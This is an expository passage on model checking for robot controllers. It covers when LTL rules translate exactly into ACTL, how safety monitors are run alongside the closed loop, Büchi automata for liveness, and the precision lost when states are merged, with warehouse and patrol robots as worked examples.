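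These losses also occur with safety formulas, so liveness is not the cause. One example is (X a) V p, which requires p up to and including the first moment just before an a. Suppose a state s has label p and two successors, u and v. State u has label a but not p, while v has label p but not a, and its only transition is to itself. An execution through u satisfies the formula because X a is true at s, so p is required only there. The execution through v satisfies it because p never fails. However, the translation A((AX a) V p) is false at s. AX a fails at s because of v, so p must also hold at the next state, and it doesn't hold at u.

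The formula again has an equivalent that translates exactly. "Just before an a" refers to a label one step ahead, so we can move the whole requirement one step later:

p and X(p W a).

The translation is "p and AX A(p W a)". W applies only to labels, and X and "and" are exact on any formula. The translation is true at s because a holds at u and p holds forever from v.

### Executions with a past

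Giacobazzi and Ranzato list next as lossy, whereas the table marks it as exact. Like Cousot and Cousot, they use a language that can also describe the past. Its executions extend infinitely far in both directions and have a marked present moment. "All executions from s" then becomes "all executions whose present state is s", and these may have reached s by different routes.

Cousot and Cousot give a two-state counterexample, which can be restated with a robot that is either clean or dirty. A clean robot may stay clean or become dirty, and a dirty robot stays dirty. Let φ be the property that the robot was clean at every earlier moment. φ holds for every execution at the state clean, because a dirty robot never becomes clean. It does not hold for every execution at the state dirty, because in some executions the robot was already dirty at an earlier moment. The abstraction of φ is therefore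 {clean}.

The formula X φ means that at the next moment, all earlier moments will have been clean. This is true of every execution that is clean now, so the abstraction of X φ is also {clean}. The state-by-state calculation instead gives the set of states whose successors all belong to {clean}. This set is empty, since even the clean state has dirty as a successor.

Splicing fails if φ describes the past, because changing what came before s′ can then change whether φ holds. Our proof that X is exact relied on putting s in front of an arbitrary execution from s′ without affecting whether φ holds from s′ onwards. In the example, a robot in the state dirty satisfies φ if it has just become dirty, but not if it became dirty yesterday.

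Evaluating a formula operator by operator can lose its entire abstraction. In the same system, the formula "after one step forward and one step back, the robot has always been clean" means the same as "the robot has always been clean", and its abstraction is {clean}. Evaluating the formula operator by operator gives the empty set.

Cousot and Cousot proved that X is exact whenever its argument depends only on the present and future. This is true of all LTL formulas in the notation used here, so the table applies to them.

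### When a whole formula translates exactly

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi call an LTL formula φ branchable if A φ and the translation φ_A are true at the same states of every closed loop. G(not alarm or F stop) is branchable, but F G dock is not. A formula that isn't branchable may be equivalent to one that is, as "X north or X south" is to "X(north or south)".

If φ_A is not equivalent to A φ, it does not express any other LTL rule about single executions either. *Expressibility results for linear-time and branching-time logics* (Clarke and Draghicescu, 1989) proves that a formula with path quantifiers has an LTL equivalent only if we can get one by deleting all the quantifiers and putting a single A in front of what remains. The theorem covers both CTL and CTL*, a larger logic that allows A and E anywhere in a formula.

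Deleting the quantifiers from φ_A gives back φ, so if φ_A is equivalent to any LTL formula, it is equivalent to φ. When the translation is not exact, φ_A therefore expresses a property of branching that no LTL formula can express. For example, "AG(not north) or AG(not south)" is true at a state when all executions from it avoid the same aisle. LTL cannot express this because a single execution does not show which alternatives were open along the way.

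The opposite question, which LTL formulas have an equivalent in ACTL, took longer to answer. Maidl (2000), in *The Common Fragment of CTL and LTL*, characterised them with a grammar. In the form in which Ranzato and Tapparo give it, it allows the following formulas, where p is a label and φ and χ are formulas already built:

- p, and "not p"
- φ and χ
- (p and φ) or (not p and χ)
- X φ
- (p and φ) U (not p and χ)
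- (p and φ) W (not p and χ)

By Maidl's theorem, A φ has an equivalent in ACTL exactly when φ is equivalent to a formula of this grammar. The label p can stand for any combination of labels, since an engineer can always add a label for that combination to the model.

The grammar allows a choice only if a label decides it. At a state where p is true, all executions take the first side of the "or", and at a state where p is false, all take the second. In the until formula, every execution through the first state without p switches there. Splicing therefore works as before. An "or" with a state condition q on one side is the special case "(q and true) or (not q and χ)". Release with a label on the left also fits, since p V χ is equivalent to "(not p and χ) W (p and χ)".

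Ranzato and Tapparo proved that α is exact for each operator of the grammar and concluded that the grammar and the branchable formulas express the same properties. So if a rule has an exact form in ACTL, we can find one by rewriting the rule within LTL and then putting A in front of each temporal operator.

An exact form also makes rejections more useful, because if the verifier rejects a state, some execution from that state violates the rule, and the engineer can replay it in simulation. By contrast, the evidence against "AG(not north) or AG(not south)" at the depot is a pair of executions that both obey the rule.

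### An exact form of the two-aisle rule

The manager's rule, "G(not north) or G(not south)", is not branchable as written, because its "or" has a path formula on each side and no label to decide between them. But there is a moment when a label does decide. Once the robot enters an aisle, the rule has become "never visit the other one". Until then, nothing needs deciding. In LTL this is

(neither aisle) W ((north and G not south) or (south and G not north)).

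The new formula is equivalent to the original rule. If an execution obeys the original rule and never enters an aisle, the left side of W holds forever. If it enters the north aisle first, G(not north) is false, so G(not south) must be true, and the first option on the right of W holds at the moment of entry. The same argument applies if it enters the south aisle first. Conversely, an execution that satisfies the new formula either never enters an aisle or avoids both until it enters one and then avoids the other forever, so it obeys the original rule.

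The new formula fits Maidl's grammar. "Neither aisle" decides when to switch from the left side of W to the right, and "north" decides between the two options on the right. The exact translation is

A[(neither aisle) W ((north and AG not south) or (south and AG not north))].

In the original warehouse, AG(not south) is true at north and AG(not north) is true at south, so the right side of W holds in both aisles. The depot is in neither aisle, and both its successors satisfy the right side. The formula is true at all three states, as it is when α is applied once to the whole rule. In the changed warehouse, the robot occasionally returns from the south aisle to the depot and then goes north, so AG(not north) is false at south. An execution from the depot can enter the south aisle without satisfying either option, so the formula is correctly false at the depot.

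The rewritten formula grows quickly with the number of zones. Suppose there are ten zones, the robot is in at most one at a time, and every run must leave at least one unvisited. The same method gives a formula that describes the first visit to any zone, then the first visit to any of the other nine, and so on until one zone is left, which the robot must then avoid forever. Written out in full, the formula has a separate ending for each of the 3,628,800 orders in which the robot could visit the ten zones. A verifier that stores identical parts only once still needs a part for each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of zones that can remain. Boker and Shaulian, in *Automaton-Based Criteria for Membership in CTL*, note that some translations from LTL to CTL must be exponentially longer than the original. They also cite a claim by Eisner and Fisman that the vast majority of properties in practical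 use can be written in both logics. This claim is a practitioners' judgement rather than a measurement, though the rules about alarms, patrols and aisles are all consistent with it.

### Testing whether an exact form exists

Checking whether a formula fits Maidl's grammar is easy. A formula that doesn't fit might still be equivalent to one that does, and the grammar gives no way to rule this out. Bojańczyk's *The Common Fragment of ACTL and LTL* (2008) provides a method for deciding whether such an equivalent exists.

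He starts from a second characterisation by Maidl, which describes the executions that break the rule. Give each state one letter that records its labels, so that an execution becomes an infinite word. A rule has an exact form in ACTL exactly when the words that break it are those matching at least one of finitely many patterns of the form

A₀* a₁ A₁* a₂ … aₙ Aₙ^ω.

Each aᵢ is a single letter and each Aᵢ is a set of letters. Aᵢ* stands for any finite string of letters from Aᵢ, possibly empty, and Aₙ^ω for any infinite string of letters from Aₙ. A pattern describes a violation as a fixed list of events separated by phases in which the letters of a given set may occur in any order and any number of times.

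Let "All" be the set of all letters. A word violates the two-aisle rule exactly when it matches "All* north All* south All^ω" or "All* south All* north All^ω". Since these two patterns cover every violation, an ACTL form must exist.

F G dock fails the test. A run violates it when the agent is out of the dock infinitely often, for example by alternating forever between docked and out. Any pattern that matches this alternating run must have both letters, docked and out, in its last set. The pattern therefore also matches runs that are docked forever from some point on, and those runs satisfy F G dock. So no finite collection of patterns describes exactly the violations, and no ACTL formula is equivalent to A(F G dock).

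To turn this criterion into an algorithm, Bojańczyk represents the violating words by a deterministic parity automaton, a finite machine that reads a word letter by letter and has one possible next state at each step. Each state has a number, and the automaton accepts a word if the highest number that occurs infinitely often during the run is even. The algorithm then checks for two kinds of fault.

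The first involves two machine states, P and Q, and a string w that leads from each state back to itself. If a string v, made from w by deleting some letters, leads from P to Q, then the machine must accept from Q every word that it accepts from P. To see why, suppose a violating word repeats w more times in a row than the pattern it matches has fixed events. At least one whole copy of w then lies within a single phase. The set for that phase contains all letters of w, so we can insert v there and the word still matches. But if the machine accepts some word from P and not from Q, inserting v can turn a violation into a non-violation, so no collection of patterns can match exactly the violating words.

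The second fault concerns the infinite end of a word. Suppose w leads from P back to P and repeating it forever gives an accepted word. If u and v both come from w by deleting letters, the machine must also accept, from P, u followed by v repeated forever. F G dock fails this requirement because repeating "docked, out" forever is a violation, but repeating "docked" forever is not.

Bojańczyk proved that a rule has an ACTL form exactly when neither fault occurs, and that the search takes polynomial time in the size of the automaton, which may be much larger than the formula. He left open whether the method could start from a nondeterministic automaton, as verification tools often do, and so avoid the exponential growth from making it deterministic.

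### A safety rule that ACTL cannot express

All the safety rules so far have exact forms, but some safety rules have none. Suppose a security robot moves between station a, station b and a vault c, and every state carries exactly one of these letters. The manager forbids the robot to open the vault at the end of a patrol that strictly alternates between the stations, because a thief could easily predict it. More precisely, no run may begin with zero or more repetitions of ab followed by c. This is a safety rule, and its shortest bad prefixes are c, abc, ababc and so on.

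LTL can express it. Call a moment a break if the robot is at a and its next letter is not b, or if it is at b and its next letter is b again. The rule says that the run starts with b, or that no c occurs up to and including the first break:

b or (((a and X not b) or (b and X b)) V not c).

The left side of V is a path formula because a break depends on the next letter. The same was true of (X a) V p, where moving the requirement one step later gave an exact translation, but no rewriting works here.

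Suppose finitely many patterns did describe the violations, and let n be the largest number of fixed events in any of them. Consider the run with n + 1 pairs ab followed by c forever. It breaks the rule, so it matches one of the patterns. That pattern has at most n fixed events, so in at least one of the n + 1 pairs, neither letter is a fixed event. Both letters of this pair lie in the same phase, whose set must contain a and b. We can therefore insert an extra a just before the pair, and the run still matches. But the new run has two a's in a row, which breaks the alternation, so it obeys the rule. This contradicts the assumption that the patterns match only violations.

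Bojańczyk's algorithm finds the same fault. A machine that recognizes the violations needs four states: "expecting a", "expecting b", "violated" and "safe". Let P be "expecting a" and let w be ab, which leads from P back to P. Deleting the a leaves v = b, which leads from P to "safe", because reading b when a is expected breaks the alternation. Reading ab in "safe" leaves the machine there, so "safe" can serve as Q. Any word that starts with c is a violation from P, but no word is a violation from Q, so the algorithm returns that the property has no equivalent in ACTL.

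Full CTL cannot express the manager's rule either. Bojańczyk states that CTL cannot express "some path begins with complete pairs ab followed by c", which is the negation of the rule. Since CTL allows negation, any formula for the rule could be negated to express this property.

This does not mean that sets of states are too coarse for the task. The language that Cousot and Cousot proved exact also includes fixed points that ACTL has no operator for. Consider the largest set S of states that satisfies

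S = not c and (not a or AX(not b or AX S)).

A state belongs to S if it isn't the vault and if, whenever the robot moves from it through a and then b, the state after that is also in S. The verifier can calculate S by starting with all states and repeatedly removing those that fail this condition. Each "or" has a label on one side, so the calculation is exact, and S contains precisely the states from which no run breaks the rule. AG, AU and the other ACTL operators repeat the same condition at every step, whereas this calculation repeats its condition every two steps.

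### Rules that need E, and what remains open

Expressing an LTL rule in CTL can require the path quantifier E, even though the rule concerns all executions. Bojańczyk found one such rule, which requires every run to consist of alternating a and b with exactly one extra a somewhere, followed by c forever. CTL can express this rule, but ACTL, which lacks E, cannot.

The difficulty for ACTL is rejecting runs without the extra a. Bojańczyk's CTL formula first requires that no run has more than one extra a and that at least one run has one. Suppose some runs lack it. Runs with and without it share a beginning, and because all runs eventually reach c, there is a last state from which both kinds are still possible. Some path from this state contains the extra a, but at least one successor leads only to runs without it. The CTL formula uses E to describe such a state and rules out its existence.

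The formula as a whole is a guarantee about every execution, but parts of it are claims about what is possible. Because of those parts, it needs a model with exactly the right transitions.

No one yet knows whether an algorithm can decide if an arbitrary LTL formula has an equivalent in full CTL. In 2018, Boker and Shaulian gave a necessary condition and a sufficient condition, but some formulas meet only the necessary one. One formula that fails the necessary condition, and so cannot be expressed in CTL, is F(p and X p), which requires p to hold at two consecutive steps.

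*Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with past and LTL* (Benerecetti, Della Monica and colleagues, 2026) solves a related problem for CTL extended with past operators such as "at the previous step" and "since". An LTL rule has an equivalent in this larger logic exactly when a deterministic Büchi automaton recognises it. Such an automaton has one possible next state for each letter it reads, and it accepts an execution if it visits certain marked states infinitely often. An algorithm using exponential space can decide whether a given LTL rule has an equivalent. Allowing the path quantifier E does not let the logic express any more LTL rules.

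F G dock still has no equivalent, because no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises it. The vault rule does have one, because a formula evaluated when the robot opens the vault can refer to the past and require that the patrol so far has strictly alternated. Whether it has depends on the robot's route, so a verifier that works with sets of states has to store that information in the state, for instance by running a monitor alongside the agent.

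## Recovering precision by adding memory to the state

ACTL cannot express the vault rule, but the four-state machine that recognizes its violations can run alongside the robot. If a verifier pairs the robot's position with the machine's current state, the rule becomes "never reach a pair that contains 'violated'". This has the form AG(not bad), which is exact. The same construction works for every safety property that LTL can express.

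### Running a monitor beside the closed loop

A monitor for a rule φ is a finite automaton that reads the labels of an execution, one state at a time. It has a set of memory values, a starting value m₀ and an update function δ. If its memory is m and the next state has the label set ℓ, its new memory is δ(m, ℓ). One memory value is "bad", and the monitor has this value exactly when the labels it has read form a bad prefix. Its memory then stays "bad", because every extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix.

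The product of the closed loop and the monitor has states (s, m), where m is the monitor's memory after it has read the labels L(s) of s. For every arrow from s to s′ in the closed loop, the product has an arrow from (s, m) to (s′, δ(m, L(s′))). An execution from s₀ begins in the product at (s₀, δ(m₀, L(s₀))). The monitor only observes and does not change what the robot does, so leaving out its memory only makes the analysis less precise. Leaving out the hidden state of a recurrent policy can make a proof unsound, because that state affects what the robot does.

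For a safety property φ, every execution from s₀ satisfies φ exactly when AG(not bad) is true at the product's starting state. The proof has two directions:

- Suppose some execution from s₀ violates φ. Since φ is a safety property, the execution has a bad prefix. The monitor has exactly one next value at each step, so the product has a matching path, and this path reaches "bad" at the end of the prefix. AG(not bad) is therefore false.
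- Suppose AG(not bad) is false. Some path of the product reaches "bad", and the closed-loop states along it form a bad prefix. Every state has a successor, so the path extends to an infinite execution, which violates φ by the definition of a bad prefix.

The engineer can start the monitor afresh at any state of the closed loop, so repeating the check for each state gives the whole set α(T), where T contains the sequences that satisfy φ.

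To check AG(not bad), a verifier starts from the initial state and keeps adding successors until it reaches a bad state or finds no new states. Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, recommend this method because it searches for a finite path, whereas general LTL verification searches for an infinite violating run. If the verifier reaches a bad state, the engineer gets a finite run to replay.

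### The two-aisle robot with two bits of memory

For the rule "G(not north) or G(not south)", the monitor needs two bits. One records whether the robot has visited the north aisle, and the other whether it has visited the south aisle. The memory starts at 00, and the rule is broken when it reaches 11. Three positions and four memory values make twelve pairs, but the north bit is always 1 in the north aisle and the south bit is always 1 in the south aisle, which leaves eight.

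| Position | North bit, south bit | Original warehouse | Changed warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot | 00 | start | start |
| depot | 10 | unreachable | unreachable |
| depot | 01 | unreachable | reachable |
| depot | 11 (bad) | unreachable | unreachable |
| north | 10 | reachable | reachable |
| north | 11 (bad) | unreachable | reachable |
| south | 01 | reachable | reachable |
| south | 11 (bad) | unreachable | unreachable |

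In the original warehouse, (depot, 00) has arrows to (north, 10) and (south, 01), and each of these has an arrow only to itself. No path reaches 11, so the verifier accepts the rule at the depot, where the state-by-state check rejected it.

In the changed warehouse, the robot can return from the south aisle to the depot. It arrives there in the state (depot, 01), and if it then goes north, it reaches (north, 11). The verifier rejects the rule and reports the run depot, south, depot, north. The product has two reachable states for the depot, one for a robot that has not yet left it and one for a robot that has been in the south aisle.

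If every run must leave at least one of ten zones unvisited, the monitor needs ten bits, with 1,024 possible values. The rewritten ACTL formula for this rule needed a part for each of 1,023 sets of remaining zones, so the two methods keep the same information. However, many verifiers describe sets of states by formulas over yes-or-no variables. These verifiers need only ten more variables for the monitor and may never have to list the 1,024 values.

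### Building a monitor from the formula

One can build a monitor by treating the negation of the rule as a list of obligations. A run breaks the rule if it meets all of them.

The negation of the two-aisle rule is "F north and F south". F north unfolds to "north or X F north", so the run can meet this obligation now or carry it over to the next step. At the depot, it carries over both obligations. In the north aisle, it meets F north and carries over F south. If it later enters the south aisle, no obligations remain and the monitor reports a violation. The possible lists of remaining obligations are {F north, F south}, {F south}, {F north} and the empty list, which correspond to the values 00, 10, 01 and 11 of the two bits.

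For some formulas, the monitor's best choice depends on later states. For example, if the obligation is φ U χ and χ is itself a path formula, the monitor cannot yet determine whether χ is true at the current step. A nondeterministic monitor has a transition for each choice. Its memory is a set of subformulas of the negated rule, so k subformulas give at most 2ᵏ memory values.

Kupferman and Vardi call a finite run informative if it meets every obligation before it ends. Some bad prefixes are not informative. Consider the clumsy rule

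G(not collision or (X dock and X not dock)).

No state is both docked and not docked, so the rule is equivalent to G(not collision), and a single collision is a bad prefix. But after the collision, the list still contains an obligation about whether the next state is docked, so the monitor reports the violation one step late. This delay is harmless because the monitor still catches every violating execution.

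Another of their examples is more serious. With the labels of the warehouse and any further label p, it reads

(G(not north or F G p) and G(not south or F G not p)) or G(not north) or G(not south).

If a run visits both aisles, the bracket requires p to be true forever from some point on and also false forever from some point on, which is impossible. The formula is therefore equivalent to the two-aisle rule. But its negation requires p to be true infinitely often or false infinitely often, and no finite run can satisfy either condition, so this monitor never reports anything. A verifier that used it would miss the violation in the changed warehouse.

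If the search finds no violation, Kupferman and Vardi therefore have the verifier test whether the formula has this defect. The test takes memory polynomial in the formula's length. The verifier can skip it if "not" applies only to labels and the only temporal operators are X and V (or G and W, after rewriting them with V), because such formulas never have the defect. Kupferman and Vardi expect defective formulas to be rare, since these contain redundancy that an engineer would normally remove. Kupferman and Lampert report in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties* that defective formulas do come up in practice, and give a construction that works for all LTL safety formulas.

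### The size of the monitor

If the memory can take n values, the product can have up to n times as many states as the closed loop. A monitor for the rules about aisles and vaults needs only four values, but some short formulas need enormous monitors.

In a warehouse version of an example from Kupferman and Vardi, a robot scans pallets, each of which has a k-bit code. After a bell rings for the first time, the next code the robot scans must be one it hasn't scanned before. An LTL formula whose length grows with k² can express this rule. A deterministic monitor must have recorded exactly which codes the robot has scanned by the time the bell rings. If two histories with different sets of codes left the monitor in the same state, some code would be new after one and a repeat after the other, and the monitor would give the wrong verdict in one case. There are 2ᵏ codes and therefore 2^(2ᵏ) sets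 of codes, so the monitor needs at least 2^(2ᵏ) states, which is a 309-digit number for ten-bit codes.

A nondeterministic monitor can do the same job with a few thousand memory values. At some point it guesses that the robot will scan the current code again after the bell. It stores the ten bits of this code and compares them with the code that follows the bell. Some guess leads to "bad" exactly when the robot repeats a code after the bell.

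Guessing is enough for a verifier because it searches every path of the product, which covers every combination of guesses and environment choices. Some path reaches "bad" exactly when some execution breaks the rule. Someone watching a real robot sees only one run and doesn't know which guess is correct, but they can store all the memory values the nondeterministic monitor could currently have and update this set after each observation. In the example, this means keeping a list of the codes scanned so far, which has at most 1,024 entries. This avoids building the deterministic monitor, which has an enormous number of values.

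The example also shows that reporting violations as early as possible can take a lot of memory. If the robot has scanned all 1,024 codes before the bell rings, the bell makes a violation unavoidable because no new code is left. A monitor that reports this at the bell must keep track of the whole set of scanned codes, even if it can guess. Kupferman and Vardi prove that, for a formula of length n, a monitor that recognizes every bad prefix needs at most 2^(2^(cn)) memory values for some constant c, and that some formulas require at least 2^(2^(d√n)) for some constant d. Both bounds hold for deterministic and nondeterministic monitors.

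A verifier only needs a monitor that recognizes at least one bad prefix of each violating execution. Kupferman and Lampert prove that every LTL safety formula has a nondeterministic monitor of this kind whose size is only exponential in the formula's length. They start from two automata on infinite words, one for the executions that satisfy the formula and one for those that violate it. Both automata are at most exponential in the formula's length, and the monitor is polynomial in their sizes.

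Guessing works only if the monitor checks for violations. Suppose a monitor instead checked for obedience to the two-aisle rule by guessing, at the depot, which aisle the robot will avoid. Every run has a correct guess, but the monitor must guess before the environment chooses. A check over all paths of the product would also include the wrong guesses, so it would reject the rule for the same reason it rejects "AG(not north) or AG(not south)".

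### Extending the method to liveness

A violation of "eventually dock" has no bad prefix, so a monitor that stops at a bad value can't detect it. The verifier uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts an execution if the automaton can visit marked states infinitely often while reading it. Every LTL formula has a nondeterministic Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the executions that violate the formula, and whose size is at most exponential in the formula's length. Büchi, McNaughton and Rabin developed the theory of automata on infinite words in the 1960s, motivated by problems in mathematics and logic (Kupferman, *Automata Theory and Model Checking*).

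The verifier builds the product as before. If the product is finite, a violating execution exists exactly when some path from the start leads to a cycle that contains a marked state.

The robot waits at its dock, may make one trip, and then retires to the dock. A run violates the rule F G dock if the robot is out of the dock infinitely often, so the automaton marks each moment when the robot is out. The product has three reachable states (waiting, trip and retired), and only trip is marked. No cycle contains the trip state because the robot never makes a second trip. The verifier therefore correctly accepts F G dock, whereas the translation AF AG dock was false at waiting.

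This check can also work with sets of states. The verifier looks for the largest set Y such that every state in Y can reach a marked state of Y in one or more steps. It starts with all three states in Y. Only waiting can reach trip in one or more steps, so Y shrinks to {waiting}. This set contains no marked state, so Y becomes empty, which means there is no violation.

Calculating Y requires a reachability calculation in every round, which Kupferman and Vardi note is often infeasible for large systems. In a finite system, the verifier can avoid this by guessing when to save a copy of the current state, then reporting a violation if the run returns to that state after passing through a marked one. This turns the search for a cycle into a search for a finite path, but it can roughly square the number of states. In an infinite state space, a run can violate a liveness property without repeating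 a state, so the absence of a bad cycle does not prove that the property holds.

### Why no richer domain is exact for every formula

A monitor is specific to one formula. A more convenient alternative would be to leave the closed loop unchanged and have the verifier compute in a domain richer than sets of states, chosen once so that every operator is exact. Ranzato proved in *On the Completeness of Model Checking* (2001) that for Cousot and Cousot's full temporal language, the only such domain is essentially the sets of executions themselves.

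"Or" alone is enough to force this result, and a short argument shows why. Let D be the collection of sets of executions that the verifier can represent. It approximates any other set T by ρ(T), the largest member of D inside T. For a largest member always to exist, any union of members of D must also be in D. Since D is at least as rich as sets of states, it also contains γ(S) for every set of states S. If "or" is exact, then for all T and T′,

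ρ(T ∪ T′) = ρ(T) ∪ ρ(T′).

Let σ be any execution starting from any state s. The set M(s) of all executions from s splits into {σ} and the rest. M(s) equals γ({s}), so it is in D and ρ leaves it unchanged. By exactness, M(s) is the union of ρ({σ}) and ρ(the rest). The second set cannot contain σ, so the first must, which means that {σ} is in D. This holds for every execution, and D contains all unions of its members, so D contains every set of executions.

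At the depot, for example, the verifier would have to represent the run that goes north separately from the run that goes south, although both start in the same state.

Ranzato also worked out what the other inexact operators require. For next, which is inexact only for formulas about the past, it is enough to add a set of states for each past moment. For an operator that reverses time, one more set of states is enough, for the closed loop run backwards. When he combined all the operators, he obtained the sets of executions of the closed loop and of its reversal.

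Giacobazzi and Ranzato then asked whether discarding information could restore exactness. This can work in arithmetic. Suppose a program describes numbers by their signs but can also represent the interval from 0 to 9. The best description of 2, of 3 and of their product is then "between 0 and 9". But if the program calculates the product from the descriptions of 2 and 3, the result is only "not negative". Without the interval, the best description of the product is also "not negative", so multiplication becomes exact.

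For sets of states, they proved that the only exact simplification is the trivial one, which represents every set of executions by the same value and so never approves any state. The argument about σ explains this result too. If a simplification is exact for "or" and contains a nonempty set γ(S), it must also contain {σ} for every σ in γ(S). But a simplification of sets of states contains only sets of the form γ(S′), and {σ} has this form only if no other execution shares σ's present state. In their language, executions have a past as well as a future, and every state belongs to more than one execution, so {σ} never has this form. If executions have only a future, a simplification can keep states such as the two aisles, from which only one execution is possible.

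The product is consistent with both theorems, which concern a fixed closed loop and require "or" to be exact for any two sets of executions, including sets that no formula describes. The product adds states to the closed loop and gives an exact answer about one rule. On the product, "AG(not north) or AG(not south)" is still false at (depot, 00), because the robot can still go either way. The memory records past choices but does not separate the futures that begin at the depot. The monitor works because AG(not bad) contains no "or" between path formulas. Until the robot enters an aisle, the formula leaves open which one the robot will avoid.

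A second rule needs a second monitor. Both can run beside the same closed loop, but the numbers of their memory values multiply.

### Two abstractions between states and executions

Ranzato and Tapparo studied two other ways to summarize a set of executions. Neither is exact for every operator, but a check that uses either one can accept rules that a check using sets of states rejects.

One way to add memory to the state is to use a sequence of sets of states S₀, S₁, S₂, …. A state s belongs to Sᵢ if every execution that is in s at step i satisfies the formula. The sequence represents all executions that are in Sᵢ at step i for at least one i. Ordinary sets of states are the special case that uses only S₀.

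This is enough for the two-aisle rule. For G(not south), S₁ contains north, because no execution that is in the north aisle at step 1 ever visits the south aisle. The second state of the run "depot, north, north, …" is therefore in S₁, so the sequence covers that run. Similarly, the sequence for G(not north) covers the run that goes south. Together, the two sequences cover both runs from the depot, so the verifier accepts the rule there.

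The method fails if no single position identifies the run. In an example adapted from Ranzato and Tapparo, a warehouse has depots 1 and 2 and aisles 1 and 2. From either depot, a robot can enter either aisle, where it stays. A run from a depot is straight if the depot and aisle have the same number, and crossed if they don't. Each depot and each aisle lies on both a straight run and a crossed run, so no single position shows which kind of run the robot is on. The verifier therefore approves no depot at step 0 and no aisle at any later step for either "straight" or "crossed". As a result, it rejects "straight or crossed", although every run from a depot is one or the other.

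The other abstraction, which Ranzato and Tapparo call the reachable state abstraction, drops the step numbers. A set S represents all executions that visit S at least once. The abstraction approves a state s if every execution that passes through s at any time satisfies the formula. It also accepts the two-aisle rule at the depot, because the aisle a robot visits identifies its run.

| Abstraction | A state is approved if the formula holds on | Exact for | Not exact for |
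|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of states | every execution that starts there | and, next, always | or, until, release |
| Sequences of sets of states | every execution that is there at step i | and, next, always | or |
| Reachable states | every execution that ever passes through it | and | or, next |

Sequences are at least as precise as sets of states and reachable states, but neither of those two is always more precise than the other. In the row for sequences, the entries for next and always assume that every state has a predecessor. If a state had none, executions could start there but could not continue an earlier run.

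Ranzato and Tapparo also list "always" (G) as exact for reachable states, but it is not exact in every closed loop. Suppose a robot can start in mud, in a shed or at a dock. From the mud or the shed it can stay where it is or move to the dock, and it never leaves the dock. The rule is G(not mud), meaning the robot is never in mud. Every execution that passes through the shed obeys this rule, so the exact answer includes the shed. A verifier that works operator by operator first evaluates "not in mud now". It approves the shed but not the dock, because some executions that pass through the dock started in mud. To evaluate G, it then requires every later part of an execution to visit an approved state. A robot that moves from the shed to the dock never visits the shed again, so the verifier wrongly rejects the shed. With sequences, the verifier avoids this error because it approves the dock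 at step 0, where only executions that start at the dock count.

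## What is lost when concrete states are merged

A verifier can list every set of states of a three-state warehouse, but a real robot's position varies continuously, and its policy may also have a hidden state. Engineers therefore often group the concrete states into finitely many cells and check the resulting small model. This grouping, called state merging, causes a loss that a monitor does not repair and that is separate from the loss caused by replacing sets of executions with sets of states.

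### The merged model

Let h map each concrete state to its cell. The merged model has one state for each cell, and an arrow from cell c to cell d whenever some state in c has a successor in d. A cell is initial if it contains an initial state. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, call this model the minimal abstraction, because removing any arrow would leave out some concrete step. Adding arrows is safe, which helps because computing the exact arrows often takes too much computation. They used such models to check an arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

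Every concrete execution has a matching path in the merged model. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be an execution. Each step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ is a concrete transition, so the merged model has an arrow from h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁), and h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … is a path. Suppose for now that all states in a cell have the same labels. The path and the execution then have the same labels at every step, so they satisfy the same LTL formulas. If every path from h(s₀) satisfies an LTL formula φ, so does every execution from s₀.

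ACTL formulas transfer for the same reason. If AX p is true at h(s), then p is true in every successor cell of h(s). Each successor of s lies in one of these cells, so AX p is true at s. The other operators quantify over whole paths, and each execution from s matches a path from h(s).

The converse fails because a path in the merged model may match no execution. This can happen to the path c, d, e when the arrow from c to d leads to one state in d and the arrow from d to e starts from another. Suppose one cell covers the floor on both sides of a glass wall. The robot enters the cell on the left side of the glass, and the dock is next to the cell's right side. The merged model has a path to the dock, so EF dock is true in the model, although the robot cannot get through the glass. Claims that something is possible therefore do not transfer from the merged model to the concrete system.

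Grumberg (2002), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, distinguishes weak preservation, where only a formula's truth carries over from the abstract system to the concrete one, from strong preservation, where its falsity does too. Merging states preserves all of CTL strongly if any two states in the same cell have the same labels and have successors in the same cells. Grouping numbers by sign meets this condition in a program that only multiplies, but not in one that also adds.

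### Labels that hold in part of a cell

Labels seldom change exactly at grid lines. Suppose a cell runs from 4 to 6 m and a shelf begins at 5 m, so half the cell is labelled "collision". Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) replace each label p with two labels in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a tutorial on merged models for robots and other machines. A cell has "must p" if all its states have p, and "may p" if at least one does. The cell at the shelf has "may collision" but not "must collision".

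To check a formula, the engineer first pushes "not" inwards until it applies only to labels, then replaces p with "must p" and "not p" with "not may p". G(not collision) becomes G(not may collision), which is false at the shelf cell even if the robot always stops at 4.5 m. This loses precision but is safe. Using "must p" under the negation as well would be dangerous. G(not must collision) is true at the shelf cell because half of the cell is free, so a verifier that checked this formula would accept a robot that hits the shelf.

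If p holds at some states in a cell but not others, the cell satisfies neither "must p" nor "not may p", so even "p or not p" fails there after the replacement. Similarly, "p or q" fails when every state in a cell has p or q but neither label covers the whole cell. An engineer can avoid this by treating "p or q" as a single label, or by drawing the cells so that no label changes within a cell.

### Merging the two aisles

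In the two-aisle warehouse, suppose an engineer merges north and south into one cell, "aisle". The depot has an arrow to the aisle cell, which has an arrow to itself. The aisle cell may be north and may be south, but it must be neither. The manager's rule becomes

G(not may north) or G(not may south).

The only path from the depot is depot, aisle, aisle, …, and it violates both halves. The verifier reports this path as a violation, but the counterexample is spurious because no robot in this warehouse ever visits both aisles.

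A two-bit monitor was enough to prove the rule in the unmerged warehouse, but it no longer is once the aisles are merged. Both labels are possible at each step in the aisle cell, so the monitor may read "north" at one step and "south" at the next, and its memory can reach 11. Splitting the cell restores the original closed loop, where the monitor works again. The ACTL formula "AG(not north) or AG(not south)" is still false after the split, because it was already false at the depot before the merge. The engineer therefore needs both the split, to distinguish the aisles, and the monitor, to track the robot's route.

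Merging can also create branching in a system that has none. If the policy and the environment are deterministic, each concrete state has one execution and the translation from LTL to ACTL loses nothing. But a cell usually contains states whose successors lie in different cells, so the merged model branches, and a verifier that checks the ACTL translation on it can lose precision from the translation as well as from the merging.

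### The corridor robot

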